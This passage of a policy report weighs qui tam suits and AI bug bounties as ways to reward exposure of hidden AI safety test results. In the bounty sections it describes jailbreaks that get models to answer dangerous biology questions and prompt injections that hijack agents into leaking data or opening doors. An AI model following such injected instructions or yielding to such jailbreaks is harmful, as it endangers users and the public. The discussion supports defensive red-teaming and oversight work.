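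The government declined to join the Janssen case, which alone accounts for about 30 percent of the year's qui tam total, so declined cases nominally brought in at least that share. This is unusual, because most of the money has historically come from suits the government joins, which by the common estimate are only about a fifth to a quarter of qui tam suits. The government presumably picks the strongest cases, and defendants settle more readily when the Justice Department is on the other side, so the difference doesn't measure the value of its help.

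### Going on without the government

In a case dating from 2012, the Janssen relators alleged that the company paid kickbacks and promoted HIV drugs for unapproved uses. After the government declined the case, they took it to trial in New Jersey and won a $1.64 billion judgment, according to the National Law Review's *The Third Circuit Joins the FCA Constitutionality Debate* (2026). If they could only have gone to the SEC, and it had declined the case, they could have done nothing more.

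The strongest argument for qui tam suits in AI safety is that a court may hear evidence that an agency ignores. An agency may ignore a report because it lacks staff who understand the evidence, has other priorities, or likes the company's product. But a relator who sues without the government needs a lawyer who will work for a share of the proceeds, and lawyers look for cases in which the government spent a lot. Even if the model is very dangerous, she might not find one if the federal contract is very small. Defendants also have to pay to fight weak suits that the government never wanted.

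The government can also decline to join a suit and later intervene to end it. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a contractor that ran three of the sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, and Ventavia dismissed her on the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Her qui tam suit alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA manipulated data and left out serious adverse events, and that the government would not otherwise have authorised and bought the vaccine. She continued alone after the government declined to join. The government later intervened to have the case dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies.

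In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, upheld the dismissal. Willett wrote that relators may bring these suits, but "the claims remain the Government's to control". He relied on *Polansky*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that gives the government broad power to intervene late in a case and dismiss it. No court tried Jackson's factual allegations, so the ruling doesn't show that they were true.

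Her theory resembles the withheld-test case. In both, a company leaves bad results out of a safety submission and the government buys the product. An administration that depended on a developer's model, or wanted to promote it, could say that a relator's suit conflicted with its AI policy. A qui tam suit therefore works well when officials are too busy to act, but much less well when they want the case to go away.

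Jackson also lost her retaliation claim. The court found the timing of her dismissal "suspicious", but she had complained about trial procedures, not about fraud on the government. The law firm Sheppard's *Fifth Circuit: Not Every Compliance Complaint Is FCA-Protected Activity* (2026) concludes from the case that the Act protects complaints about regulatory compliance only if they are connected to such fraud. An AI safety researcher would naturally tell her manager that a model is dangerous, but she may not think to mention what the company told its federal customer, and the Act would protect her only if she did.

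### The constitutional challenge

Some judges think Congress had no right to let private people bring these suits, because a relator sues in the name of the United States without any official having chosen her to do so. They rely on Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the President (the Vesting Clause), sets out how federal officers are appointed (the Appointments Clause), and requires the President to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed (the Take Care Clause).

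In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida became the first to strike down the qui tam provisions on these grounds. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had accused her employer and related companies of misrepresenting patients' conditions to Medicare. The government declined to take over the case, and she litigated it for five more years, according to the National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026). The judge held that Zafirov was in effect an officer of the United States, because a relator has significant authority and a continuing position, and that nobody had properly appointed her.

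The Eleventh Circuit overturned that ruling on September 1, 2026, in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* (2026). All three judges agreed that a relator doesn't hold a continuing position. Her role ends with her case, she can earn at most one payment, and she can't hand the role to a successor as an official would. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that the court compared her to a surgeon in an old precedent whom the government paid for each pension applicant he examined. An officer needs both a continuing position and significant authority, so the court didn't have to decide whether a relator has significant authority.

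The court therefore never decided how much authority a relator has, or whether the President keeps enough control over her. Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* (2026) notes that control had dominated the oral argument. The trial court must now decide the Vesting and Take Care arguments, where control matters most. In November the Eleventh Circuit also sent back a second qui tam suit, about a program for disadvantaged small businesses (Minsky, *11th Circ. Revives Fla. Small Biz Qui Tam After Key Ruling*, 2026).

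Two other appeals courts have the question before them. The Third Circuit heard Janssen's appeal in March 2026 and then referred the case to mediation, so it may settle before any ruling. In the Fifth Circuit, a Texas medical practice is fighting an $8.2 million judgment for fraudulent Medicare billing, and the Justice Department is defending the qui tam provisions (Lyskawa, 2026, *DOJ Defends FCA's Qui Tam Constitutionality At 5th Circ*). The full Fifth Circuit upheld the provisions in 2001, but Judges Stuart Kyle Duncan and James Ho have both questioned that decision. Ho objected that relators "are neither appointed by, nor accountable to, the President" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *New Hope Emerges for Constitutional Challenges to Relator Suits*). Willett also seems to doubt that the Act is constitutional, based on a blog post's description of his separate opinion in the Jackson case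 (A Plebe's Site, 2026, *Suing the Government in the Government's Name*).

Every appeals court that has ruled on the question has sided with relators. The usual answer to the Take Care argument, as a Congressional Research Service report on these suits explains, is that the government keeps enough control over them. Jackson's defeat supports that answer, since the government ended her suit years after declining to take it over. This is awkward for supporters of qui tam, because the government's power to stop a relator helps protect the Act in court but also limits what a relator can do when the government is the obstacle.

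Supreme Court Justices Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett said in 2023 that there are "substantial arguments" against the provisions, but in May 2026 the Court turned down a case that raised the issue. For now a relator can sue anywhere in the country, but her case may take ten years, and she has to consider whether the provisions will last that long. The SEC's program avoids this risk because the agency brings every case itself. Congress could protect an AI law by adding an SEC-style award that would still apply if the courts struck down private suits.

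### Cybersecurity contractors as a precedent for AI

A relator has to prove that the defendant knowingly made a false claim for federal money and that the falsehood was material. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not an honest mistake. The Act (*31 U.S.C. §§ 3729-3733*) defines material as "having a natural tendency to influence" payment.

Cybersecurity cases most resemble AI safety violations, because the contractor delivers something that works but lies about how safe it is. The Justice Department has made such cases a priority since 2021. In March 2025 it announced a $4.6 million settlement with MORSECORP, a defence contractor that had graded its own compliance with the Pentagon's security rules. The company reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later told it the true score was −142, but it didn't correct the record for almost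 a year, and by then it had received a subpoena. The relator received $851,000 of the settlement.

In July 2025, Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies genetic sequencing machines with software vulnerabilities while claiming that the software met security standards. The government didn't have to allege that any hacker had broken in. That helps a relator in an AI case, where nobody may yet have used the dangerous capability. But Illumina and MORSECORP both settled, so neither case shows how a court would have judged the claims.

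An earlier case also shows that a relator can succeed in a cybersecurity suit without the government joining. Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity director at the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, accused the company of hiding its poor security from the Pentagon and NASA. In 2018, the government declined to join his suit. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, on the second day of the trial, and Markus received $2.61 million, or 29 percent.

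Defence contracts require companies to follow a published list of security controls, so a relator can compare what the contractor reported with what it did. The analogy to AI is weaker in this respect because dangerous-capability tests have no such list. S. 5601, the Senate bill on the Pentagon's AI suppliers, would help by giving suppliers a legal duty to report acute risks, which would make it harder for them to argue that the Pentagon never asked about those risks.

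### What a relator would earn in the withheld-test case

The developer in the withheld-test case has a federal customer, so the employee can at least file a suit. Whether she gets further depends mainly on the contract. If the developer promised to disclose every test for dangerous capabilities and then sent invoices after hiding one, she has a good claim. If it sold the agency a model without promising anything about testing, she would have to argue that the safety report persuaded the agency to buy, the type of argument Jackson made about the vaccine.

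The developer would reply that the result wasn't material, because the agency wanted help with paperwork, it got a model that does paperwork well, and its staff weren't going to build weapons. Under the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Escobar*, if the government keeps paying after it learns the truth, that is strong evidence that the falsehood didn't matter to it. Payments it made in ignorance are much weaker evidence. ArentFox Schiff's *Third Circuit Hears Oral Arguments in $1.6 Billion Johnson & Johnson Appeal* reports that the relators' lawyer made this point in the Janssen appeal. An agency that depends on a model might well keep paying for it after the employee comes forward, which would damage her case.

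Suppose she can prove all of this and the agency has paid 20 invoices totaling $40 million. At an assumed $20,000 per invoice, the penalties come to $400,000. The larger uncertainty is how much the agency lost.

| What the court finds | Loss | Tripled, plus penalties | Her share if the government joins | Her share if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency would never have bought the model, and the whole price counts as its loss | $40 million | $120.4 million | $18.1–30.1 million | $30.1–36.1 million |
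| The model was worth a tenth less than the agency paid | $4 million | $12.4 million | $1.9–3.1 million | $3.1–3.7 million |
| The agency lost nothing | $0 | $0.4 million | $60,000–100,000 | $100,000–120,000 |

The cybersecurity settlements suggest the middle row is more realistic than the top one. Companies also usually settle for less than triple damages. With double damages and no penalties, the recovery in the middle row would be $8 million, and she would get between $1.2 million and $2 million if the government joined.

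None of these amounts depends on the danger to the public. If the agency cared about arithmetic, the employee could earn more for reporting a hidden test that showed the model was slightly worse at arithmetic than for reporting one that showed it could help with biological weapons.

### Paying relators when the government has lost no money

If the developer sells only to private customers, its false safety report doesn't lead to any claim for federal money, even if the omission and the danger are the same as in a sale to the government. The government has no loss to triple and no false invoices to penalise, so there is no recovery for the relator to share. Indirect sales sometimes count, for instance when a federal contractor buys the model and passes on the cost, but an ordinary consumer subscription doesn't.

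Congress could fill this gap by putting a qui tam clause in an AI safety statute, with fixed penalties in place of damages. The statute would have to specify the developer's duty, such as publishing the results of certain tests, and whether a careless omission breaches it. It would also have to define what counts as one violation. The House draft on AI would have set penalties of up to $1 million a day. If a model stayed on sale for 90 days with a false safety report, the maximum penalty would be $90 million, and a whistleblower's 20 percent share would be $18 million. If Congress instead set the penalty at $1 million per false report, the share would be $200,000.

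Patent law shows what can happen when that definition is wrong. Until 2011 anyone could sue a company for marking its products with a false patent number and keep half of a penalty of up to $500 per offence. In 2007 one relator sued Solo Cup over the markings on its cup lids. While his case was under way, an appeals court decided in another case that every item was a separate offence. Solo Cup had made nearly 22 billion lids, so the theoretical penalty was almost $11 trillion. He lost in 2010, and Congress soon took away the public's right to bring such suits.

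A clause that relied only on penalties would also invite a new constitutional argument. In 2000, the Supreme Court held that relators had standing to sue because the government had assigned them part of its own claim for damages. Without damages, a relator would have to rely on the government's interest in having people obey its laws. A federal appeals court accepted that interest as sufficient in a 2010 patent-marking case, but the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the question.

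The secrecy rules would also need to change. When the government declines a case today, the court normally unseals the complaint so that anyone can read it. In the withheld-test case, the complaint might describe how to get past the model's refusals and the output it then produces about biological weapons. A statute would have to let the relator give those details to the court and the government without ever making them public, while still letting the public learn that the company had hidden a test.

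## How bug bounties pay outsiders, and what AI companies' bounties cover

Bug bounties, unlike government rewards, don't require a broken law or a penalty. Software companies have offered them for years, and AI developers now use them to test how well their models refuse dangerous requests.

### From the rules to the payment

A bounty starts with published rules that list the products people may test and the flaws that earn money. In 2025, Google's *Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered the software that Google publishes for anyone to use. A tester who showed they could tamper with the code of one of Google's most sensitive projects could earn between $3,133.70 and $31,337. Most other flaws in the same project were worth $500 to $7,500, and flaws in experimental projects earned nothing.

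The rules also protect testers. Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in most countries, and a bounty gives testers permission within stated limits. Many companies add a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules. But a company can only authorise attacks on its own systems, as Google warns testers.

A tester who finds a flaw reports it privately, with enough detail for the company to reproduce it. Google asked for a working demonstration, the affected version and a description of how an attacker might use the flaw. Staff first pick out the reports worth investigating, a step called triage, then try to reproduce each flaw and rate how serious it is. Google's panel based its rating on the most dangerous attack it could think of, even if the tester had missed it. If several people reported flaws with the same cause, Google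 typically paid only once.

The company then repairs the flaw and may let the researcher publish what she found, which is called coordinated disclosure. Under OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025), for example, when outsiders report security flaws, the company adds the flaws to a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and credits the researchers.

The company running a bug bounty writes the rules, judges the reports and pays the rewards. Under Google's rules, the decision to pay is "entirely at our discretion" and the company can cancel the program at any time. An SEC whistleblower can appeal a denial to a federal court, but a bounty hunter can usually only complain in public. Public complaints have some force, because fewer testers will soon report bugs to a company that cheats them.

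Google also does not pay its own or its partner companies' employees for flaws in software they develop. Otherwise a programmer could plant a flaw and collect money for finding it. The rule makes sense for software, but it excludes the people who know most about how a product works.

### What a flaw is worth

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its payments for reports of security flaws, such as bugs that let an attacker take over a user's account. The best findings can now earn up to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Nobody has received that sum yet. It comes from an example in which OpenAI multiplies a base payment of $100,000 by 1.30 because the flaw is in a recent feature and by 1.15 because the report is very good (Punto Informatico, *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*). Testers with a long record in the program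 get a further bonus, which must be another 15 percent to bring the total to $171,925.

The old rates were low. Punto Informatico reports that the firm Parameter Labs had received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that, in another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577.

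Advertised maximums are a poor guide to what testers usually earn. In spring 2026, when OpenAI's maximum for a security flaw was $100,000, the news site DIGIT reported that the average payment over the previous three months was $590.95.

Testers also risk finding nothing, or finding a flaw that someone else has already reported. If a tester expects to spend 100 hours trying for a $25,000 prize and thinks she has a one-in-twenty chance of winning it, her expected pay is $12.50 an hour. The company pays only for success. In February 2025, Anthropic invited people to break the safeguards on a demonstration version of its Claude model. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers held more than 300,000 chats with it in a week, and four teams shared $55,000. That is about $162 per researcher, far less than it would have cost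 to hire each of them for the week.

Outsiders may also look in places where employees don't. *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 proposal from Rethink Priorities, cites a study of bounties by Finifter and colleagues (2013). In one case from that study, an outsider's attack on Google's Chrome browser led the company to review a whole component, where it found several more flaws. Finifter and colleagues described their evidence on this point as anecdotal, but it suggests that counting paid reports can understate what a company learns from them.

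### What AI companies pay for

When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in 2023, it asked people not to submit model safety problems and gave them a separate form for those, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI now runs two safety bounties, and Anthropic and Google have their own programs.

Two of the four programs pay mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of questions it should refuse. The figure for the top payment in OpenAI's public program comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and Google's comes from Mezha's *Google платитиме до $30 000 за виявлення багів у штучному інтелекті*. The figures for the other two programs come from the companies' own pages.

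| Program | What earns the most | Top payment | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | A serious flaw that testers can reproduce consistently, with a suggested fix | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | A universal jailbreak that passes a set biology challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a nondisclosure agreement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to harmful biology questions | $35,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a nondisclosure agreement |
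| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | An attack that makes a major AI product take harmful actions | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | The public |

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, mainly for problems with AI agents, which can browse the web or use other software on a person's behalf. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that make someone's agent send the attacker that person's private data. Such an attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI also pays for reports of ways to extract its proprietary information or get around account bans, though fixing those problems protects the company at least as much as the public.

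This program excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take specific steps to fix them. "The goal of this program is to reward for bug fixes," the company says in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Requiring a specific fix suits a faulty login page, which an engineer can repair, but developers often have no such fix for a dangerous capability, so a tester who found one could have trouble claiming a payment.

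Google's exclusions are similar. SecurityWeek reports that they cover prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, and quotes Google's view that a bounty isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Yet one of Google's examples of a top-priority flaw is a hidden instruction that makes its home assistant open a door. Google apparently pays for prompt injections that make a product do something harmful, but not for those that only change what a model writes.

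The biology bounties come closest to covering the danger in the withheld-test case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 to the first person who used a single prompt to get the model to answer all five of the company's biosafety questions without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize and turned the bounty into an ongoing private program for GPT-5.6 and later models. The program may pay smaller amounts for partial success.

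Anthropic gives testers in its program free access to a version of its latest model with the same protections as the public one. It shares a set of harmful biology questions with them and pays more for getting more detailed and accurate answers from the model. Anthropic judges the answers by its "sole criteria and discretion" (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). The top prize is more than double the $15,000 maximum in an earlier program.

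Both companies are paying people to test a safeguard, the layer meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. If nobody wins, the safeguard may be strong, but the model behind it could still be very dangerous. A winner has shown that the model answers the company's questions, but not that a person with no training could use the answers to make a weapon. Testing that would take a much longer experiment.

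### Few published results

OpenAI's public safety program has paid for very few reports. DIGIT counted two in the program's first few days, at an average of $500 each. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, later counted six, with a recent average of $250, the program's minimum. OpenAI announced the program in March 2026, not July 2025 as the post says, and the post describes the biology prize as it stood before July 2026. OpenAI therefore probably made the six payments in less than four months, a higher rate than the post's start date implies.

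OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded reports of 409 flaws in about three years by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That is roughly 11 a month, compared with perhaps two a month for the safety program. The safety program is newer and narrower, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI rejects good reports. According to the forum post, the likeliest explanation is that the products are already fairly robust, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or why.

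Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products by the time it launched a separate AI bounty program in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, Google paid $17 million across all its bounty programs in 2025.

The two biology programs are even harder to judge. Neither company's program page gives the number of universal jailbreaks it has paid for, how serious they were or how long the repairs took. Anthropic reported that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on an earlier test of the same kind of safeguard. That much effort makes a result more credible, but a regulator would also want to know how often people have succeeded since and whether the company fixed what they found.

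### What testers have to keep secret

In software, publication usually follows a repair, but the biology programs don't allow it. OpenAI's April terms put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's testers may reveal that the program exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed, or information about the models they tested.

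There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and publishing a model's answers about biological weapons could help somebody build one. But the terms also cover facts that wouldn't help anyone cause harm. If a tester found a universal jailbreak in June and the company released the model in July without fixing it, she couldn't publicly disclose even those dates.

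The agreement also binds people who might otherwise have spoken freely. The Rethink Priorities proposal raised this concern in 2023, when people were posting odd and alarming chatbot conversations online and policymakers were paying attention. A tester who wants the prize money reports privately instead, so a bounty could inform the company but reduce what the public learns about AI risks.

The SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers would protect a tester only if she told the SEC about a possible securities violation. Anthropic's published terms list no exception that lets testers report to regulators, although the agreement that testers sign may contain one. If an AI law had its own rule against agreements that impede reporting, the rule would have to cover outside testers as well as employees.

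### Machine-written reports

AI has also made bounties harder to run. A language model can produce a long, confident and wrong report about a software flaw in seconds, and a person then has to work out why it is wrong.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a free tool that much of the internet uses to transfer data, ended the project's bounty in January 2026. Curl had received seven AI-generated submissions within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). He had tried asking people whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it, and people he banned could open new accounts. A ban on AI would have lost good reports too. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of more than a hundred written with AI's help that had led to fixes.

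In March 2026 Google began to require stronger proof for some reports to its open-source bug bounty program, which CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) described as a refusal to accept AI-generated submissions. That evidently wasn't enough, because on October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in that program. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) quotes the notice on Google's rules page and the company's statement. Google still accepts reports about tampering with the software it distributes, and some product flaws still qualify under its cloud bounty. It has promised an update in early 2027.

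Bad reports do so much damage because companies must pay people to check them. In an invented example, an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs two hours to check each report. If one report in five is valid, the company spends $1,000 on checking for every real flaw. If AI brings in so many bad reports that only one in fifty is valid, the company spends $10,000 per real flaw, even though the bounty may be only $500. The people sending bad reports bear almost none of this expense. Each report takes them almost no effort and has a small chance of earning a bounty.

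Valid reports can also cause trouble when they arrive faster than projects can fix the flaws. HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, paused the Internet Bug Bounty in spring 2026, as Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports. A group of software companies had funded the program since 2012, and it had paid more than $1.5 million for flaws in software that many of them share. About 80 percent of the money went to people who found flaws and only 20 percent to repairs, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne said that AI had sped up discovery and that open-source projects could not keep up with the repairs. Better screening wouldn't solve that problem, because the projects need more people to make repairs.

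Some companies are changing their rewards instead. Google cut its rewards for Chrome and raised some for Android, where it now favours flaws that are hard for AI tools to find, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. The top Android reward is now $1.5 million. OpenAI's new 15 percent bonus for a good demonstration should also favour careful testers, although Clubic notes that the company doesn't present it as an answer to machine-written reports.

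A public bounty for dangerous AI capabilities would probably be even more expensive to run. An engineer can often confirm a software flaw by running the demonstration, but few people know enough to confirm that a model gave correct and useful help with a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid much of the problem by vetting applicants first, but this also keeps out capable people with no record in the field.

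### The 2023 proposal and a 2026 critique

The Rethink Priorities proposal came out before any of these AI safety programs existed. Its main example was a contest OpenAI held in 2022 for feedback on problematic answers from ChatGPT, which it had recently released. The contest drew 1,500 entries, and OpenAI gave 20 winners $500 each in credits for its services. One researcher thought none of the entries had taught OpenAI's staff anything important, and blamed the contest's design. OpenAI never published the entries.

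The proposal recommended three kinds of bounty. In the preferred kind, an independent organisation or a government would define dangerous capabilities and pay members of the public who could get models already on sale to display them. Prizes could reach $1 million, and the organisers would publish every submission they judged safe. The second kind was a contest in which a developer's panel would pay up to $10,000 for the submissions it found most useful. The third would pay trusted testers up to $100,000 and give them deeper access to unreleased systems. The proposal estimated that a trial of the independent version would cost up to $500,000.

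He argued for independence mainly on the economic grounds that companies will spend too little on safety bounties, because most of the benefit goes to the public. Today's biology bounties resemble the third kind but have smaller prizes and tighter secrecy. In all four programs in the table, the developer judges reports about its own products.

The author also doubted that bounties would remain a good idea as models improved. A public hunt for dangerous capabilities might produce real instructions for weapons, or lead someone to run a risky experiment outside a secure setting. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, replied that well-resourced people with bad intentions would find such capabilities anyway, so it was better for well-meaning testers to find them first. His company sells bounties, but he has a point about software, where the owner can usually fix a flaw before attackers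 use it. A developer can't always remove a capability from a model so easily, and nobody can take back a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are already public. These difficulties favour paying only vetted testers, at least for biology.

The 2026 forum post largely takes bounties for granted and argues that they cover too little. Its author wants developers to pay for any flaw that could cause substantial harm, publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, raise the top prizes and let more people take part. OpenAI requires attacks that hijack agents through hidden instructions to work half the time. The post objects that a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once, but that rule doesn't apply to the biology bounty. The objection is stronger against the demand for a *universal* jailbreak, because somebody who wants to make one pathogen doesn't need a technique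 that works on every question. Under that demand, a tester who gets a single very dangerous answer can receive at most a partial award.

One of the post's more modest suggestions is that developers should study whether their safety bounties help at all. This is worth studying because so few results have been published. The companies could answer part of the question now, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing how many valid reports they received and how long each repair took.

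### Who could earn a bounty in the withheld-test case

Suppose an outside biologist suspects that the developer's new model can help an untrained person make a weapon. If the developer had a program like OpenAI's and accepted her, she could earn up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. If her jailbreak worked on only one dangerous question, the company would decide whether to pay her anything. Under rules like Google's, she would get nothing for either, because jailbreaks are out of scope.

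The employee knows about the withheld test, but none of these programs pays for showing that a company hid a result. Even if she won the full $50,000 prize for something they do cover, the safety report would not change, and her nondisclosure agreement would stop her from telling anyone else about the danger. The prize would also be less than a tenth of the $540,000 that reporting cost her on average, without legal protection, in the earlier example.

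In an independently judged bounty, the judges would set the threshold for a dangerous capability before anyone began testing, so the developer couldn't narrow the rules afterwards or dismiss an embarrassing result like the biologist's. If the model crossed the threshold, the judges could tell a regulator at once and publish a short notice of the result, without the prompts or answers. Anyone could then compare the notice with the developer's safety report. If the developer had claimed in the report that the model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons, an authority would have a reason to demand the company's test records.

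The contradiction wouldn't prove that anyone had lied. The developer could reply that its own tests had missed the problem, which happens often enough to be believable, and only an insider or an internal document could show that they hadn't. The judges would also need the developer's consent or a legal safe harbor for their testers.

The judges could go further and offer money for proof that a developer had left a test out of its report. The employee could then claim the money, but she would have to hand over confidential company records. She would need an authority with legal powers to protect her from dismissal or a lawsuit and to order the company to produce the rest of the file, because a private prize-giver can do neither.

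## What the evidence says about paying for reports

Supporters of whistleblower rewards usually cite the money the programs bring in. In the first ten years of its program, the SEC collected almost $5 billion in sanctions and paid more than $1.1 billion to 214 whistleblowers. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* quotes these figures but warns that they don't prove the program deters anyone.

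Recovery totals also don't show how many cases would have come out anyway. Auditors, journalists and regulators find some frauds themselves, and some employees would report without a reward. A hypothetical program recovers $100 million a year and pays 20 percent of it to whistleblowers. If three-quarters of the money came from cases that would have surfaced anyway, the program added only $25 million. After the $20 million in awards, the government is $5 million better off, before staff costs.

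Total recoveries can also make a program look less effective than it is. A reward that deterred every violation would produce no recoveries. To measure a reward's effect, researchers have to compare places, companies or periods in which whistleblowers could expect more money with others in which they could expect less.

### More reports

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, left out those that courts dismissed or companies settled for small sums, and read about 800 news articles on each case. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management or board first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees did so in 17 percent of these cases, more than any other group, compared with about 10 percent for auditors and 7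 percent for the SEC.

The researchers then compared health care with other industries. Employees who expose health-care fraud can often bring a qui tam suit because the federal government pays for much of American health care, but employees in most other industries can't. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health-care frauds, compared with 14 percent of the frauds in other industries.

Dyck and colleagues tested three possible explanations for this gap besides money. The first was that rewards merely attracted false accusations, but health care had fewer weak lawsuits than other industries. The second was that close regulation made health-care workers more sensitive to wrongdoing, but employees in regulated industries generally weren't more likely to expose a fraud. The third was that health-care companies had fewer layers of management, so more employees could see what executives did.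 Employees did report more often in flatter industries, but the health-care gap remained after the researchers accounted for this.

The study's weakness is its small sample. Judging from its percentages, employees exposed about nine of some 22 health-care frauds, so the result would have changed noticeably if two or three cases had been different. Of the 17 employees whose names became public, about five had filed qui tam suits.

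It is hard to earn money by exposing a fraud without a reward law. A former trainee at the energy company Dynegy tried to bet against its shares, then stopped when he realised he was breaking insider-trading rules. He offered his information to an investor, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, and got only a small consulting contract from the lawyer. Dyck and colleagues also found no sign that the whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, although their data covered only about two years after it passed.

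A better test would change only the reward. Appeals-court rulings in 1994, 2002 and 2007 came close to this by making qui tam suits more lucrative in some parts of the country. One weakened the Justice Department's control over settlements in suits it had declined to join. The others let whistleblowers claim more damages than first alleged and seek penalties far above the damages. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used 5,138 suits from 1994 to 2012 to compare the courts bound by these rulings with the others, before and after each ruling.

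Whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more suits where the rulings applied. The average district court received fewer than three suits a year, so the increase was roughly one extra suit per court every four or five years. The extra money doesn't seem to have attracted weaker suits. The Justice Department investigated for 36.5 percent longer on average, which the researchers take as a sign that the suits gave it more to investigate. It joined 3.2 percent more of the suits, and 3 percent more ended in a settlement.

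This is the best evidence that larger rewards bring more reports, but it shows the direction of the effect better than its size. It is hard to estimate how many dollars each ruling added to a relator's expected award, so nobody can use the 6.9 percent figure to predict what doubling an award would do. Comparisons between states are less encouraging, because stronger state incentives for qui tam suits have been associated with longer cases but not with more cases.

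Dey and colleagues found no evidence that larger rewards lead employees to skip internal reporting and go straight to the government, as companies often worry. Among employees who sued, the share who had told the company first did not fall after the rulings, and the estimate is precise enough that a drop of more than 1.5 percentage points is unlikely. But the study could not include employees who had nothing to sue over because their company fixed the problem, so it can't show whether a larger reward would have led them to skip internal reporting.

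*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an earlier draft by the same researchers, sounded less confident. It noted that only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally first and only 30 percent of the suits had settled, and it raised the concern that rewards trigger many meritless allegations. Those averages don't show whether the suits would have been better with smaller rewards, a question that the comparison around the court rulings does address.

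Filing figures alone would exaggerate what the extra suits achieve. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) uses Justice Department records on nearly 6,000 completed suits. The number of health-care suits that ended in a settlement stayed at around 75 a year from 1995, even though whistleblowers kept filing more. But the total value of those settlements rose from about $81 million in 1995 to more than $4 billion in 2012, partly because of a single $1.5 billion settlement.

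### What relators lose and gain

A reward can encourage reporting only if it compares well with what people expect to lose. In Dyck and colleagues' small group of named employees, 82 percent said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they wouldn't report again.

Dey and colleagues found less bleak outcomes in a larger group. They read the lawsuits of 897 employees who had first complained internally. The employees alleged that their companies had ignored 60 percent of the complaints and investigated only 6 percent, and 37 percent said their company had fired them. But the 89 whistleblowers whose career profiles the researchers found online had, on average, started a new job about a year after leaving, and 52 percent of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones.

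They also compared up to 1,168 whistleblowers with similar colleagues at the same companies. The whistleblowers' income was $5,500 to $6,500 a year lower, and the gap was still there ten years after the suit. The researchers estimated the average relator's expected reward at about $140,000, enough to cover a $6,500 annual loss for more than 20 years.

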